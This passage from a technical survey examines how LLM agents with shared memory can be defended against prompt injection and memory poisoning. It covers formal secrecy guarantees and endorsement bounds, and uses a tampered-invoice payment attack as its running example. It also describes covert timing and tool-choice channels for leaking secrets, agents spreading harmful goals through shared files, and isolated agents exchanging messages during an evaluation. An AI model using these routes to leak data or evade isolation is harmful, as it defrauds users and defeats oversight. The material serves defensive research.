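PPMF blocks legitimate actions when source information is missing. With 20 per cent of it missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent carried out only 81 per cent of confirmed actions. Poor retrieval has a similar effect. When Xu and colleagues added 20 irrelevant memories and let the agent retrieve 10, it completed 79 per cent of confirmed actions, because it often failed to find the memory that held the confirmation. Retrieving 20 memories raised this to 99 per cent.

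A rule that covers the whole context blocks more legitimate actions than one that checks each argument. Ouyang and Hou set up 13 legitimate actions, including payments, emails and file access, in which trusted and untrusted data appeared together. Blocking every sensitive action in a context with untrusted data stopped all 13. Checking each argument, and replacing bad values with trusted ones where possible, allowed nine of them to go ahead without letting any of the attacker's values through.

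By comparison, filters that check what the agent saves seem to have small drawbacks. In the MemPoison tests, almost all of them lowered accuracy on tasks without an attack by less than 1.5 percentage points. The exception was a standard filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, which lowered accuracy from 94 to 61 per cent.

None of these figures includes the user's time. TMA-NM's 100 per cent score for legitimate actions counts only actions that trusted sources had confirmed. TMA-NM sent every other legitimate action to the user, and Louck notes that nobody has measured how often two independent sources exist for routine work. An accounts department that deals mostly with established suppliers might see few approval requests, but one that pays many new suppliers would have to approve most payments by hand and would risk confirmation fatigue.

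## Memory and state shared among several agents and users

Suppose the clerks in an accounts department each have an agent, and the agents share one memory. On Monday, Ana's agent reads Acme's tampered invoice and saves the false account number in the shared memory. On Tuesday, Ben asks his agent to pay Acme. Neither Ben nor his agent has seen the invoice, but the agent can find the number in memory and pay the wrong account. The same can happen to any clerk who pays Acme, and their agents may save new notes that repeat the false number.

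Only one user's agents read and write a private memory, so its design can concentrate on where each entry came from. A shared memory also needs rules about who may propose, finalize or read an entry. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current multi-agent frameworks control read access crudely. They either share everything, which exposes private data, or give each agent its own store, which stops agents from learning from each other.

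Permission to write to shared memory doesn't determine which proposed entries everyone should rely on. Ana's agent was allowed to save a note about Acme, but the number in it was wrong. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the choice of which entries become shared as a problem separate from access control. Errors can also arise when agents write at the same time. If Ana's agent corrects the number while Ben's is saving an older copy, the old number may overwrite the correction. *AIM* (September 2026), a paper on shared memory, finds no benchmark that tests whether a memory stays correct when several agents update it at once.

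A bad entry can spread through shared stores, messages and files. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which a jailbreak spread among up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. In another experiment, researchers gave agents harmful goals and switched off their memory tool, and some agents passed the goals on through shared files. The AgentLeak tests showed that private data can also spread through messages between agents without an attacker. The survey also covers leaks in which a search over a common store returns another user's entries. Keeping separate stores, filtering searches by owner or checking the owner of each result can stop those leaks, but none of these measures helps with a bad entry that everyone is supposed to see.

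### Reading rights that follow current permissions

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, describe a system from Accenture with a private store for each user and a shared store. It saves what agents learn as short fragments. Each fragment has a permanent record of the user it came from, the agents that wrote it, the resources they consulted and the time. A separate set of permissions states which agents each user may call and which resources each agent may consult, and these can change at any time. Agent a, working for user u at time t, may read fragment m only if

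A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

where A(m) is the set of agents that wrote the fragment and A(u, t) is the set of agents the user may call at that time. R(m) is the set of resources behind the fragment, and R(a, t) is the set that the reading agent may consult.

Suppose Ana's invoice agent consults the supplier mailbox and the contract archive, then writes a note about Acme's prices. Ben may call the invoice agent and a payment agent, so the first condition holds for him. But the payment agent can't read the note, because it may consult only the mailbox and the ledger, not the archive.

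Because the system checks permissions at the time of reading, taking away an agent's access to the archive also hides every older fragment that drew on the archive. This works only if the record of each fragment's resources is complete, so a new fragment based on an old one has to inherit the old one's resources. The formula doesn't check who owns a fragment, so the system also needs the separate private stores.

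Read and write policies can change a fragment as it leaves or enters memory, for example by removing names. In the experiments, the read policy returned fragments unchanged, while the write policy had GPT-4o redact, anonymize or paraphrase them before saving. Rezazadeh and colleagues claim provable adherence to access policies but acknowledge that language models may sometimes breach them. The claim is reasonable for the formula, which is simple enough for ordinary code to enforce, but not for redaction by a language model.

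The three tests mostly measured how much work sharing saves:

- Five users with full access asked questions about 609 news articles. When half of their questions overlapped, shared memory reduced calls to the knowledge bases by up to 61 per cent compared with separate memories, and average accuracy stayed above 90 per cent.
- Four users with different roles and permissions worked on 200 invented business questions. Sharing again reduced the number of calls, but the questions had no correct answers, so the test did not measure accuracy.
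- Five users asked 100 science questions repeatedly while the researchers granted permissions and then withdrew them. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources they had permission to use.

None of the tests included an attacker. *GateMem* (2026), a later benchmark with 91 long conversations among several parties, tests whether an agent with shared memory helps authorized people, refuses others and forgets information on request. These aims were consistently in tension across the memory designs and models it tested.

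### Values that start as proposals

Collaborative Memory controls who reads a fragment, but has no step at which a proposal becomes final. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a language with such a step, developed at Shanghai Jiao Tong University for writing workflows in which agents and people pass work to each other. The developer declares each shared value in advance and can state who may propose it (the source policy) and what makes it final (the commit policy). In the paper's writing workflow example, only the writer may propose the draft and only the reviewer may propose the verdict, which becomes final only when a person agrees.

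An agent's output starts as "proposed". It becomes "validated" after XFlow checks its format and the other declared conditions, and "committed" once it satisfies the commit policy. As in a database, other users shouldn't rely on a change before it is committed. XFlow also records which values depend on others, so if an account number changes, it can cancel or recompute a dependent value such as "ready to pay".

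For the account number, a developer might declare something like this:

```
account_number:
  type: string
  source_policy: supplier_register_only
  commit_policy: requires_human
```

Li and colleagues built XFlow for reliability, to stop one agent's invented fact or malformed output from becoming the basis for everyone else's work. It does not guarantee security. A format check accepts any well-formed account number, so if the developer lets an agent that reads invoices propose the number and sets the commit policy to automatic, an attacker's number in an invoice becomes final without anyone reviewing it.

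### A label for each entry

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an operating system for agents in which trusted code mediates access to models, tools and storage. Its approach to memory starts from a problem with labelling whole sessions. Suppose an agent reads a user's public preference, a trusted but secret email and an untrusted public web page in one session. The combined label is "untrusted, secret", and if everything saved from the session gets that label, even the preference becomes almost useless.

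AgentKernel labels each memory entry separately:

1. It divides the session into segments with known sources.
2. It extracts the facts that might be worth saving.
3. For each fact, it works out which segments support it.
4. It searches for the least restrictive label under which the fact remains valid, allowing a small, fixed loss of usefulness.
5. If several labels qualify and none is less restrictive than the others, it keeps them all.

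The preference can then remain "trusted, public" even though the agent read a web page in the same session. Entries are private by default. To share one, a user must name its readers, put it in a workspace for a particular task, or approve its export. AgentKernel never shares highly sensitive entries automatically.

An attacker could exploit the third step by writing an invoice that appears to quote Ana, so that AgentKernel attributes the false account number to her and labels it as trusted. MemLineage has a similar weakness when a language model judges which sources influenced a note. Session labels avoid this error because they don't depend on working out which source supports which fact.

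Zou and colleagues accept the risk because session labels make too much memory unusable, and because AgentKernel separately restricts which files and network addresses a tool may use. These restrictions would stop a mislabelled note from causing a tool to send files to an unknown server. They wouldn't stop the false payment, since the payment tool has to contact the bank. Zou and colleagues argue for the design but don't test it against attacks, and they leave formal verification to later work.

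### Ten endorsements and a panel

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a design from Stony Brook University and AWS, lets trust in a memory entry come from other users' decisions about it. An agent can access memory only through a few fixed operations, and a person or a verifying model must confirm an untrusted value before a sensitive tool can use it. PerMIT logs each confirmation with the exact content and the tool. In its community tier, these confirmations count as endorsements of a shared entry.

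Each identity can endorse an entry once. When an entry has enough recent endorsements for a particular tool, it becomes "community-confirmed", and later users' agents can use it with that tool without asking. The live tests set this threshold, called the quorum, at 10.

A single rejection doesn't delete an entry, because an attacker could then remove useful knowledge just by rejecting it. It starts a dispute instead:

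1. PerMIT stops the entry's promotion and marks it as disputed. People can still use it if they confirm it themselves.
2. The next eligible users who need the entry become the panel, up to a maximum of 31, and their decisions count as votes.
3. If 20 accept the entry, it can be promoted again. If 12 reject it, PerMIT removes it from the shared tier.

A full panel of 31 always reaches a decision, because if fewer than 20 members accept an entry, at least 12 have rejected it. PerMIT also limits how often people can reject entries and holds them accountable for false rejections.

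The dispute rule matters more than the number of endorsements required. Suppose honest reviewers miss a poisoned entry 40 per cent of the time and the attacker controls two identities. The attacker needs eight honest endorsements and would get them, on average, after showing the entry to 20 reviewers. With the dispute rule, any one of the twelve who notice the poison can stop the entry's promotion. In simulations without the rule, promotion became almost certain as more people saw the entry.

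### The bound on promoting a poisoned entry

A poisoned entry can be promoted in two ways. Either it reaches the quorum before anyone rejects it, or somebody rejects it and the panel wrongly accepts it. Jiang and colleagues add the two probabilities to get an upper bound for one attempt. If honest reviewers catch poison with the same probability q in both stages, the bound is

(1 − q)^(N − f) + Σ C(k − s, h) × (1 − q)^h × q^(k − s − h)

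with the sum running from h = m − s to h = k − s. N is the quorum, k is the size of the panel and m is the number of acceptances it needs. The attacker controls f identities, of which s can sit on the panel, and h is the number of honest panellists who miss the poison.

The paper's example uses q = 0.6, f = 2 and s = 1, so each honest reviewer misses poison 40 per cent of the time. To reach the quorum without a dispute, the attacker needs eight honest reviewers in a row to miss it:

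0.4⁸ ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07 per cent

On the panel, the attacker has one vote and needs 19 more from the 30 honest members. On average, 12 of them will miss the poison. The probability that at least 19 do is the sum of the probabilities for 19, 20, 21 and so on:

0.00545 + 0.00200 + 0.00063 + 0.00017 + … ≈ 0.0083, or 0.83 per cent

The total is about 0.90 per cent per attempt.

A larger quorum reduces only the first part. Raising it from 10 to 20 makes an undisputed promotion extremely unlikely, but the bound falls only from 0.90 to 0.83 per cent, because the panel's size and acceptance threshold haven't changed. The accuracy of the reviewers has a much greater effect. With the quorum at 10 and everything else unchanged, the formula gives the following percentages:

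| Poison caught by each honest reviewer | Promoted without a dispute | Accepted by the panel | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.7 | 43.1 | 44.8 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| 60 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 70 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.023 |

The bound also covers only one attempt. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.9 per cent chance, at least one would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. A community therefore also needs to limit how many entries a newcomer can submit.

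The risk of wrongly removing a good entry is smaller. If honest panellists accept good entries 90 per cent of the time, it is at most about 3.8 per cent by the paper's formula, and it was below 1 per cent in the simulations.

### Reviewers who make the same mistake

The panel term assumes that each honest reviewer is an independent chance to catch the poison. If all the reviewers run the same language model, an entry that deceives one may deceive them all. In the extreme case, the reviewers always all reach the same verdict, so with a 40 per cent error rate the attacker would succeed 40 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the panel.

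Real reviewers would probably fall between that extreme and full independence. Jiang and colleagues varied how closely reviewers' verdicts agreed and found that shared errors raised both the bound on promoting poisoned entries and the risk of removing good ones. They recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users. Because of shared errors, 31 agents running one model provide much weaker protection than 31 people with separate information.

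The researchers also tested nine attack strategies in five billion simulated promotion attempts. An attacker who reacted to each verdict and stopped at the right moment succeeded about 43 times as often as one who just showed the entry to 12 people. No strategy exceeded the bound. These results support the mathematics, but the researchers chose the reviewers' accuracy, so the simulations don't measure how accurately real people or models would review entries.

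In a simulation, 120 users shared 122 entries, two of them poisoned. Reusing confirmed entries reduced the approvals required of each user by an average of 2.36, or 38 per cent. Raising the quorum from 3 to 14 added only 0.64 approvals per user and lowered the bound from about 61 to 1 per cent, a factor of 58, assuming that reviewers caught 40 per cent of poisoned entries before a dispute and 60 per cent on the panel. A moderate quorum is therefore worth having because it adds few approvals, though raising it further soon stops helping.

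### Communities of up to 90 agents

Jiang and colleagues then let communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents build shared knowledge without human help. The agents worked on telecom support tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and saved lessons that other agents reviewed. Each community used a single model for everything, including the reviews, so it lacked the variety that the researchers recommend.

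Twelve payloads containing direct memory injections were submitted through the normal route, and none became community-confirmed. Even if one such payload in five got through on average, all 12 would still fail about 7 per cent of the time. Showing with reasonable confidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 failures in a row. The result is good evidence that the protocol does not routinely promote crude injections, but it can't confirm a bound of 0.9 per cent.

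The payloads also don't represent an attacker who keeps rewriting an entry until the reviewers accept it, which Jiang and colleagues leave as an open question. An entry can fail to be promoted because too few agents review it. The agents worked one after another, so at most five agents could review an entry from the 85th of 90, and in a community of 12 no panel could ever complete a decision. Finally, the test counted only promotions, not whether an individual agent accepted a payload for its own use before promotion.

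To measure how useful the knowledge was, the researchers gave it to new agents and tested them on 24 tasks that the communities had not seen, with two attempts at each. The table shows the average completion score out of 100 for communities of 90. "Unfiltered" means the agent received shared entries without the promotion filter.

| Model | No shared knowledge | Expert manual | Community-confirmed | Unfiltered |
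|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 88.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.2 | 74.0 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| GLM-5 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 96.9 | 100.0 |

Across all four community sizes, confirmed knowledge raised the score by 13.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.2 for Kimi K2.5. GLM-5, which had little room to improve, gained 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The other two models improved mainly on one type of problem, faults with picture messages. In a similar test on banking tasks, shared knowledge helped none of the models, probably because they could already find the information in the supplied documents.

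Unfiltered knowledge did better than confirmed knowledge with all three models, so the benefit comes from sharing experience, and the filter appears to reduce that benefit in exchange for security. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the filter reduced 71 entries to 48. Confirmed knowledge with that model rose from 7 entries in a community of 24 agents to 48 in a community of 90, while reviews per agent rose only from 13.9 to 14.3.

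### Acme's account number as a shared entry

If Ana's agent saves the attacker's account number as a shared fragment in Collaborative Memory, Ben's agent can read it as long as Ben is allowed to call the agent that wrote it and his own agent is allowed to consult the supplier mailbox. No reading rule has failed, because nobody has learned a secret, but the rule doesn't check whether the invoice was trustworthy, so Ben's agent might pay the attacker $4,200.

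In AgentKernel, the number should have the label "untrusted" when Ben's agent finds it, while Ana's own instructions about paying Acme remain trusted. A payment tool that requires a trusted recipient would then reject the number, provided AgentKernel had identified the number's source correctly. With XFlow, the declaration above would keep the number on the invoice out of the shared value, because only the supplier register may propose a value.

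PerMIT would prompt Ben to confirm the number before his agent used it. A department with six clerks could never collect ten endorsements, so each clerk would have to check the number personally. In a company with hundreds of clerks, the attacker might control two accounts and wait for eight honest endorsements. A clerk who compares the number with the supplier register would almost certainly catch it, but one who only looks for suspicious text would probably miss it. If most clerks only look for suspicious text, the catch rate could be 40 per cent or lower. The bound would then be 45 per cent or higher, which gives little protection.

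Once the entry is promoted, every payment to Acme could go to the attacker without anyone being asked. Even if a panel removes the entry before then, clerks who have already approved the number may still have a confirmed copy in their own memory, and their agents can keep paying the attacker until somebody deletes that copy too.

Endorsements seem better suited to knowledge that many users can test for themselves, such as how to fix a phone's picture messages. Ten clerks who approve the same account number may all have relied on the same forged invoice. For payments, a supplier register with one accountable owner is probably safer than a vote. The shared memory can then store a reference to the register's entry instead of the account number.

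## What can be guaranteed and what cannot

Many of the designs described so far come with proofs, but of different properties. The two main secrecy properties are non-interference and explicit secrecy. The difference matters because an outsider who never receives a secret may still be able to work it out from what the agent does.

### Two runs of one agent

Suppose Borden, a supplier, must not learn the prices of its rival Acme. An agent reads Acme's latest invoice and then has to reply to an offer from Borden. It has two tools, each of which sends Borden a standard letter and takes no text from the agent. If Acme charged more than 4,000 dollars, the agent asks Borden for a quote. Otherwise it declines the offer. The table shows two runs that differ only in Acme's price.

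| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acme's price (secret) | $4,200 | $3,900 |
| Tool the agent calls | `request_quote` | `decline_offer` |
| What Borden receives | A request for a quote | A polite refusal |
| Data copied from the invoice | None | None |

Non-interference means that changing the secret changes nothing an observer sees. This agent violates it, because Borden receives different letters in the two runs. If Borden knows the rule, it learns whether Acme charges more than 4,000 dollars.

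Explicit secrecy only rules out copying the secret. The test for it replays the exact steps from run 1 with the price from run 2. Borden still receives a request for a quote, because that step doesn't use the price, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy. If the request had included Acme's price, the replay would have sent 3,900 instead of 4,200, and the agent would have failed.

In symbols, let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that look the same to the observer, and let ≈ mean "looks the same to the observer". The two properties are

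non-interference: run(d₁) ≈ run(d₂)

explicit secrecy: g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

where g is the combined effect of the steps that the agent took when it started from d₁. Under non-interference the agent may choose different steps for d₂, and the observer must still see no difference. Under explicit secrecy the steps stay fixed.

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy for FIDES because they consider non-interference too restrictive. Non-interference would more or less forbid an agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects after any tool that might have read a secret. Once the agent had opened Acme's invoice, it couldn't send Borden an unrelated holiday greeting. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise.

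Part of this drawback arises because FIDES chooses each step as it goes. SPA checks a complete plan, so its program-counter label would make it reject the two letters to Borden but not the holiday greeting.

### How much a choice can reveal

Suppose an observer can see which of eight permitted actions an agent takes at each step, where one of the eight may be doing nothing. A choice among eight carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A random 16-digit number contains

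log₂ 10¹⁶ ≈ 53.2 bits

and 53.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 17.7, so an agent needs at least 18 steps to reveal any such number completely. With 17 steps it could distinguish only 8¹⁷, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁵, of the 10¹⁶ possible numbers.

Real secrets are often easier to guess. In many payment card numbers, the first eight digits identify the issuer and anyone can calculate the last digit from the others. An observer who knows the issuer needs only seven more digits, or about 23 bits, which eight steps are enough to reveal.

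These figures are upper limits. An agent reaches them only if it encodes information in its actions, which it has no reason to do without an injected instruction. FIDES can prevent such an instruction from determining those actions if the developer applies both of its basic policies to every tool whose use an outsider can observe, because FIDES then allows a call only if the decision to make it is trusted.

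The number and length of the answers an agent accepts from untrusted text limit how much an attacker can influence it. FIDES can let a one-bit answer from untrusted text affect a consequential action, but twenty such answers can select among 2²⁰ outcomes, or about a million. If a company has 1,000 approved suppliers and the agent narrows them down with yes/no questions about an attacker's invoice, ten answers let the attacker choose any supplier on the list.

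The labels in FIDES don't record how many answers the planner has read. Combining twenty "yes/no" labels gives another "yes/no" label, so a policy that accepts one answer also accepts twenty. A developer who relies on short answers should probably limit how many the planner reads per task, as well as their type.

### Conversations as programs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, track the agent's choices as well as its data. Their paper, which first appeared in February, extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built entirely from functions. They add three operations for conversations with a language model:

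- `@e` sends the value of `e` to the model as the next prompt. It adds the prompt and the response to the conversation and returns the response as data or as code.
- `fork e` runs `e` in a copy of the conversation and then discards the copy.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

These operations are enough to implement an ordinary agent loop, a planner that generates code, or a quarantined model. To query a quarantined model, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends it the untrusted text and keeps only the answer.

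Values carry labels, and so does the conversation, because a model's response may depend on anything earlier in it. One of the paper's examples shows why labels on the data alone are not enough. In outline, a program does this:

```
tell the model "x is false"
if secret is true:
    tell the model "x is true"
ask the model for x
```

If the secret is true, the second message makes the conversation secret, and the answer is correctly labelled "secret". If the secret is false, the program skips that message, so the conversation and the answer "false" both stay public, although the answer reveals the secret. In that run the program sent no data that depended on the secret, so a system that tracks only data flow has nothing to label "secret".

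To prevent this, the interpreter does not let a program add a prompt to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret. The program above therefore stops with an error if the secret is true.

Garby and colleagues prove a form of non-interference for this language. If two programs differ only in data that an observer may not see, and both finish, then everything the observer may see is the same in both. Such theorems are called termination-insensitive because they do not cover leaks that depend on whether a program finishes. The example program stops without finishing if the secret is true and finishes if it is false, so anyone who notices whether it finished learns the secret.

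The theorem also restricts how a program may test labels, because the result of a test can reveal information. The simplest permitted test stops the program unless a value has an acceptable label. This is enough for a payment tool, which only has to refuse an untrusted account number.

The proof in the first version of the paper assumed that a model always gives the same response to the same conversation. A later version allows random responses and includes proofs that the researchers checked with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. Both versions treat all data sources as part of the program, so neither fully models the outside services that a real agent calls. Neither version assumes that the model resists injections.

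The paper tests the approach on an agent that has to send a meeting reminder to whoever wrote the user's last email. The email contains a false notice that the meeting has been cancelled. An ordinary agent sends a cancellation. In the protected version, the planner writes the program before it reads the email, and the email tool requires a trusted subject and body. The theorem then guarantees that nothing in the email can change either. A quarantined model still extracts the recipient's address from the email, and the tool accepts it without a check, so an attacker could redirect the reminder. For Acme's invoice, the developer would need to put the check on the account number.

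Garby and colleagues criticize guarantees that ignore control flow, the way data determines which steps a program takes. They regard explicit secrecy as weak, especially for agents that write programs. For example, a program can test whether each digit of a secret 16-digit number is 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write the matching digit into a new text. Every digit it writes is a constant from the program, so a system that only tracks copying labels the text "public". The program can then send the complete number in a single email. The minimum of 18 steps doesn't apply, because the choices happen inside the program, where the observer doesn't see them.

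This criticism applies less to FIDES than to agents that run generated code. Everything the FIDES planner writes after reading a secret gets the secret's label, so the planner can't produce a public copy in this way. An observer can still learn about the secret from the planner's choice of tools, but only at the rates worked out above.

### A reference agent that ignores injections

A calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free violates non-interference, even if the user wants this. A developer could write a release policy that permits it, but would need a new policy for every task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a different standard, relative security. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same mediator, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent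 is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart, they could also do so using the reference agent.

The main example is an agent that summarizes an email for a user called Alice. It first looks up her account number, and it also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task doesn't need. The attacker's email tells the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's server and put Alice's account number in the address. Dongol compares a "leaky" and a "fenced" version of the agent:

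| Step | Reference agent | Leaky summarizer | Fenced summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the account number | Looks up the account number | Looks up the account number |
| 2 | Reads the email | Reads the email | Reads the email, and the mediator withdraws the web tool |
| 3 | Writes the summary | Requests the attacker's page | Requests the attacker's page, and the mediator refuses |
| What the attacker sees | Nothing | The account number | Nothing |

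The fenced version is relatively secure, but the leaky version is not, because it contacts the attacker's server and the reference agent never does. Both versions write the summary after the third step.

Dongol proves that such fences keep the agent relatively secure, whatever its plan, if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the mediator permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The theorem covers injections that each produce a single tool call. It assumes that the times at which the model obeys them don't depend on the secret or on the mediator's replies, and that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

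The fence has to come before the agent reads any untrusted text. If the agent gives up its email tool only after reading the email and then a secret, an injection in the email can make it send the secret first. Giving up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret is also too late, because the agent may already hold other private data from an earlier session.

Fences can also block useful work. If the mediator withdrew the payment tool when the agent opened Acme's invoice, the agent couldn't pay the invoice in that session. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same mediator and can't pay either. Even a mediator that refuses every request satisfies the definition, so a developer has to measure completed tasks separately.

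Dongol points out another weakness in the definition. Suppose the reference agent lets an outsider guess a 16-digit number and answers only whether the guess is right. An injection makes the real agent send the whole number. The real agent still counts as relatively secure, because the outsider could have told any two numbers apart by guessing one of them to the reference agent. Yet each guess reveals very little, while the injection reveals all 53 bits at once. Dongol therefore defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the reference agent's inputs may not depend on the secret. The fence theorem satisfies this version too.

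Relative security catches some leaks that explicit secrecy permits. In one of Dongol's test cases, a quarantined model reads the user's private notes together with the attacker's text. The plan then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the model's answer. Both digits are public constants, so a check on the data allows either message, but the attacker's text can make the answer depend on the notes. The case is based on CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL's strict mode, which labels values with the conditions they depend on, should close this channel, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

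The proofs cover 25 small example agents and run to about 31,600 lines in Isabelle, another program for checking mathematics. Dongol generated them with the help of Claude Code. Isabelle checked every proof, which reduces the concern about using AI to write them, but people still have to judge whether the definitions describe real agents.

Many real agents fall outside those definitions. Relative security needs a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses each call as it goes. It also excludes tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. It covers only leaks, not a payment to the false account on Acme's invoice.

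### Channels that nobody meant to provide

Dongol analyses a simplified agent that needs approval for each exact action, as in SecureClaw, and finds that it can still leak information through timing. In the example, a user approves one exact reply, and an injection tells the agent to send a piece of private data instead. If the private data differs from the reply, the mediator refuses the injected message and the agent sends the reply at its usual step. If they are identical, the mediator allows the injected message, and the same text goes out one step early. An attacker who measures when the message arrives can therefore learn whether the private data matches the reply, even though the text alone doesn't reveal this.

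In 1973, Butler Lampson described the general difficulty as the confinement problem. He asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without it passing that data to the program's owner. Files and messages are the obvious routes, but the program could also encode data in the customer's bill. Lampson used the term covert channels for routes that nobody intended to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on the load of a shared computer. A program could alternate between heavy and light work, and another program on the same machine could read the pattern as bits.

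Agents have many such channels, including the time between calls, the length of a message and the number of web searches. If an agent waits either one or two minutes before each routine call, each delay carries one bit, and 54 calls are enough to reveal a random 16-digit number. The FIDES guarantee does not cover timing or the length of network packets. Refusals can also reveal information. In one of Dongol's examples, an attacker learns a private setting by seeing which request the mediator refused.

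Lampson noted that a system could hide these signals by slowing a program down or adding pointless activity, and that limiting how much a channel carries would take fewer resources. For an accounts agent, it seems sensible to send outgoing messages at fixed times and to keep the reasons for refusals inside the company. Completely removing such channels is probably worthwhile only if the secrets are very valuable.

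### What every guarantee assumes

The proofs use different models, but they rest on a few common assumptions:

| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| No access bypasses the mediator | The agent can read a secret or send a payment by a route that has no check. |
| The labels are right | The check works as designed but gives the wrong answer. |
| The trusted code is correct | One error can undermine every policy at once. |
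| Displays are faithful | The user approves something different from what the agent will do, or the screen itself leaks data. |

The first assumption covers reading as well as acting. In Dongol's model, untrusted text may enter the AI model's context only after the mediator has allowed the read, because otherwise a fence could come too late. If an agent makes several tool calls at once, the mediator must decide them one at a time. An agent with its own unmonitored browser satisfies neither condition. Isolation can also fail between agents. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages and files during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026.

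Labels are most likely to be wrong when a source seems to belong to the user. Dongol notes, for example, that a calendar isn't trusted data if outsiders can add invitations. Memory causes a similar problem. Some of Dongol's results assume that the model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the mediator can return withdrawn tools when a new session starts. An agent that saves notes on Acme's invoice on Monday and loads them on Tuesday breaks this assumption. A developer could fix this by treating the notes as untrusted text, but the agent would then lose its payment tool again when it opens them on Tuesday.

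The third assumption is a reason to keep the trusted part small. Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that no model output can make their gate perform a forbidden action if the gate always follows its rules and every action passes through it. The conclusion follows almost directly from these conditions, so nearly all the work is in building a gate that meets them. A proof about an algorithm also doesn't cover mistakes in the program that implements it. The later version of the LLMbda work reduces this problem because its proofs are about the Lean code that runs the agent. Lean itself and the code that connects the agent to outside services still have to be correct.

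Most of the designs rely on the user's judgement at some point, so what the user sees matters. Suppose an approval window shows "Pay Acme, 4,200 dollars" but leaves out the account number. A careful clerk would approve it, and the mediator, working correctly, would pay the attacker. The window should show the values the tool will receive, and trusted code should generate it without using any wording from the invoice. It also shouldn't load images or other outside content, since EchoLeak used an image on the user's screen to send data out.

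### Failures outside information flow

Even if all these assumptions hold, a label doesn't show whether a value is true or whether using it is wise. Bhattarai and Vu claim only authorization security for their design, meaning that it prevents forbidden actions. They distinguish this from overall safety, which would prevent all harmful outcomes. For example, somebody who is allowed to send emails can still send a harmful one.

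A falsified summary can cause harm without any forbidden flow. Suppose the quarantined model reads the tampered invoice and reports that Acme has changed banks. The agent may show this to the user, correctly marked as untrusted. If the user believes it and types in the attacker's account number, the system will treat that number as trusted, as in the SPA example.

A planner can also make mistakes that no attacker caused. Costa and colleagues note that models misread requests and make unnecessary calls even when all the data is trusted. An agent might write 42,000 instead of 4,200 when it fills in a payment from the user's own instructions. The system would still label the wrong amount "trusted", because no untrusted data influenced it. Non-interference doesn't prevent this error either, because it only limits what outsiders can change or learn.

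The third kind of failure is a permitted action that the user did not want. A user might allow payments to Acme but intend to dispute one invoice. If the agent pays that invoice, the recipient is approved, the data is trusted and every check passes. Attackers can also exploit differences between what is permitted and what the user wants, as they did in the SecureClaw tests on AgentDojo.

Garby and colleagues met this limit when they tested an agent written in their language on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They ran 144 combinations of task and attack three times on each of three models, and two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded. This total slightly overstates the defence's success, because in 97 of the combinations the attack needed a step that the user's task would never involve, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47 combinations, two of 423 attacks succeeded,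 which is still only about 0.5 per cent.

In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the contents, as the task required, and paid the attacker. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to endorse data, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer do legitimate tasks of this kind. CaMeL failed on the same case in its developers' tests, and they placed the case outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of information-flow defences in general. That seems right for this case, since the user had told the agent to make whatever payment the file described.
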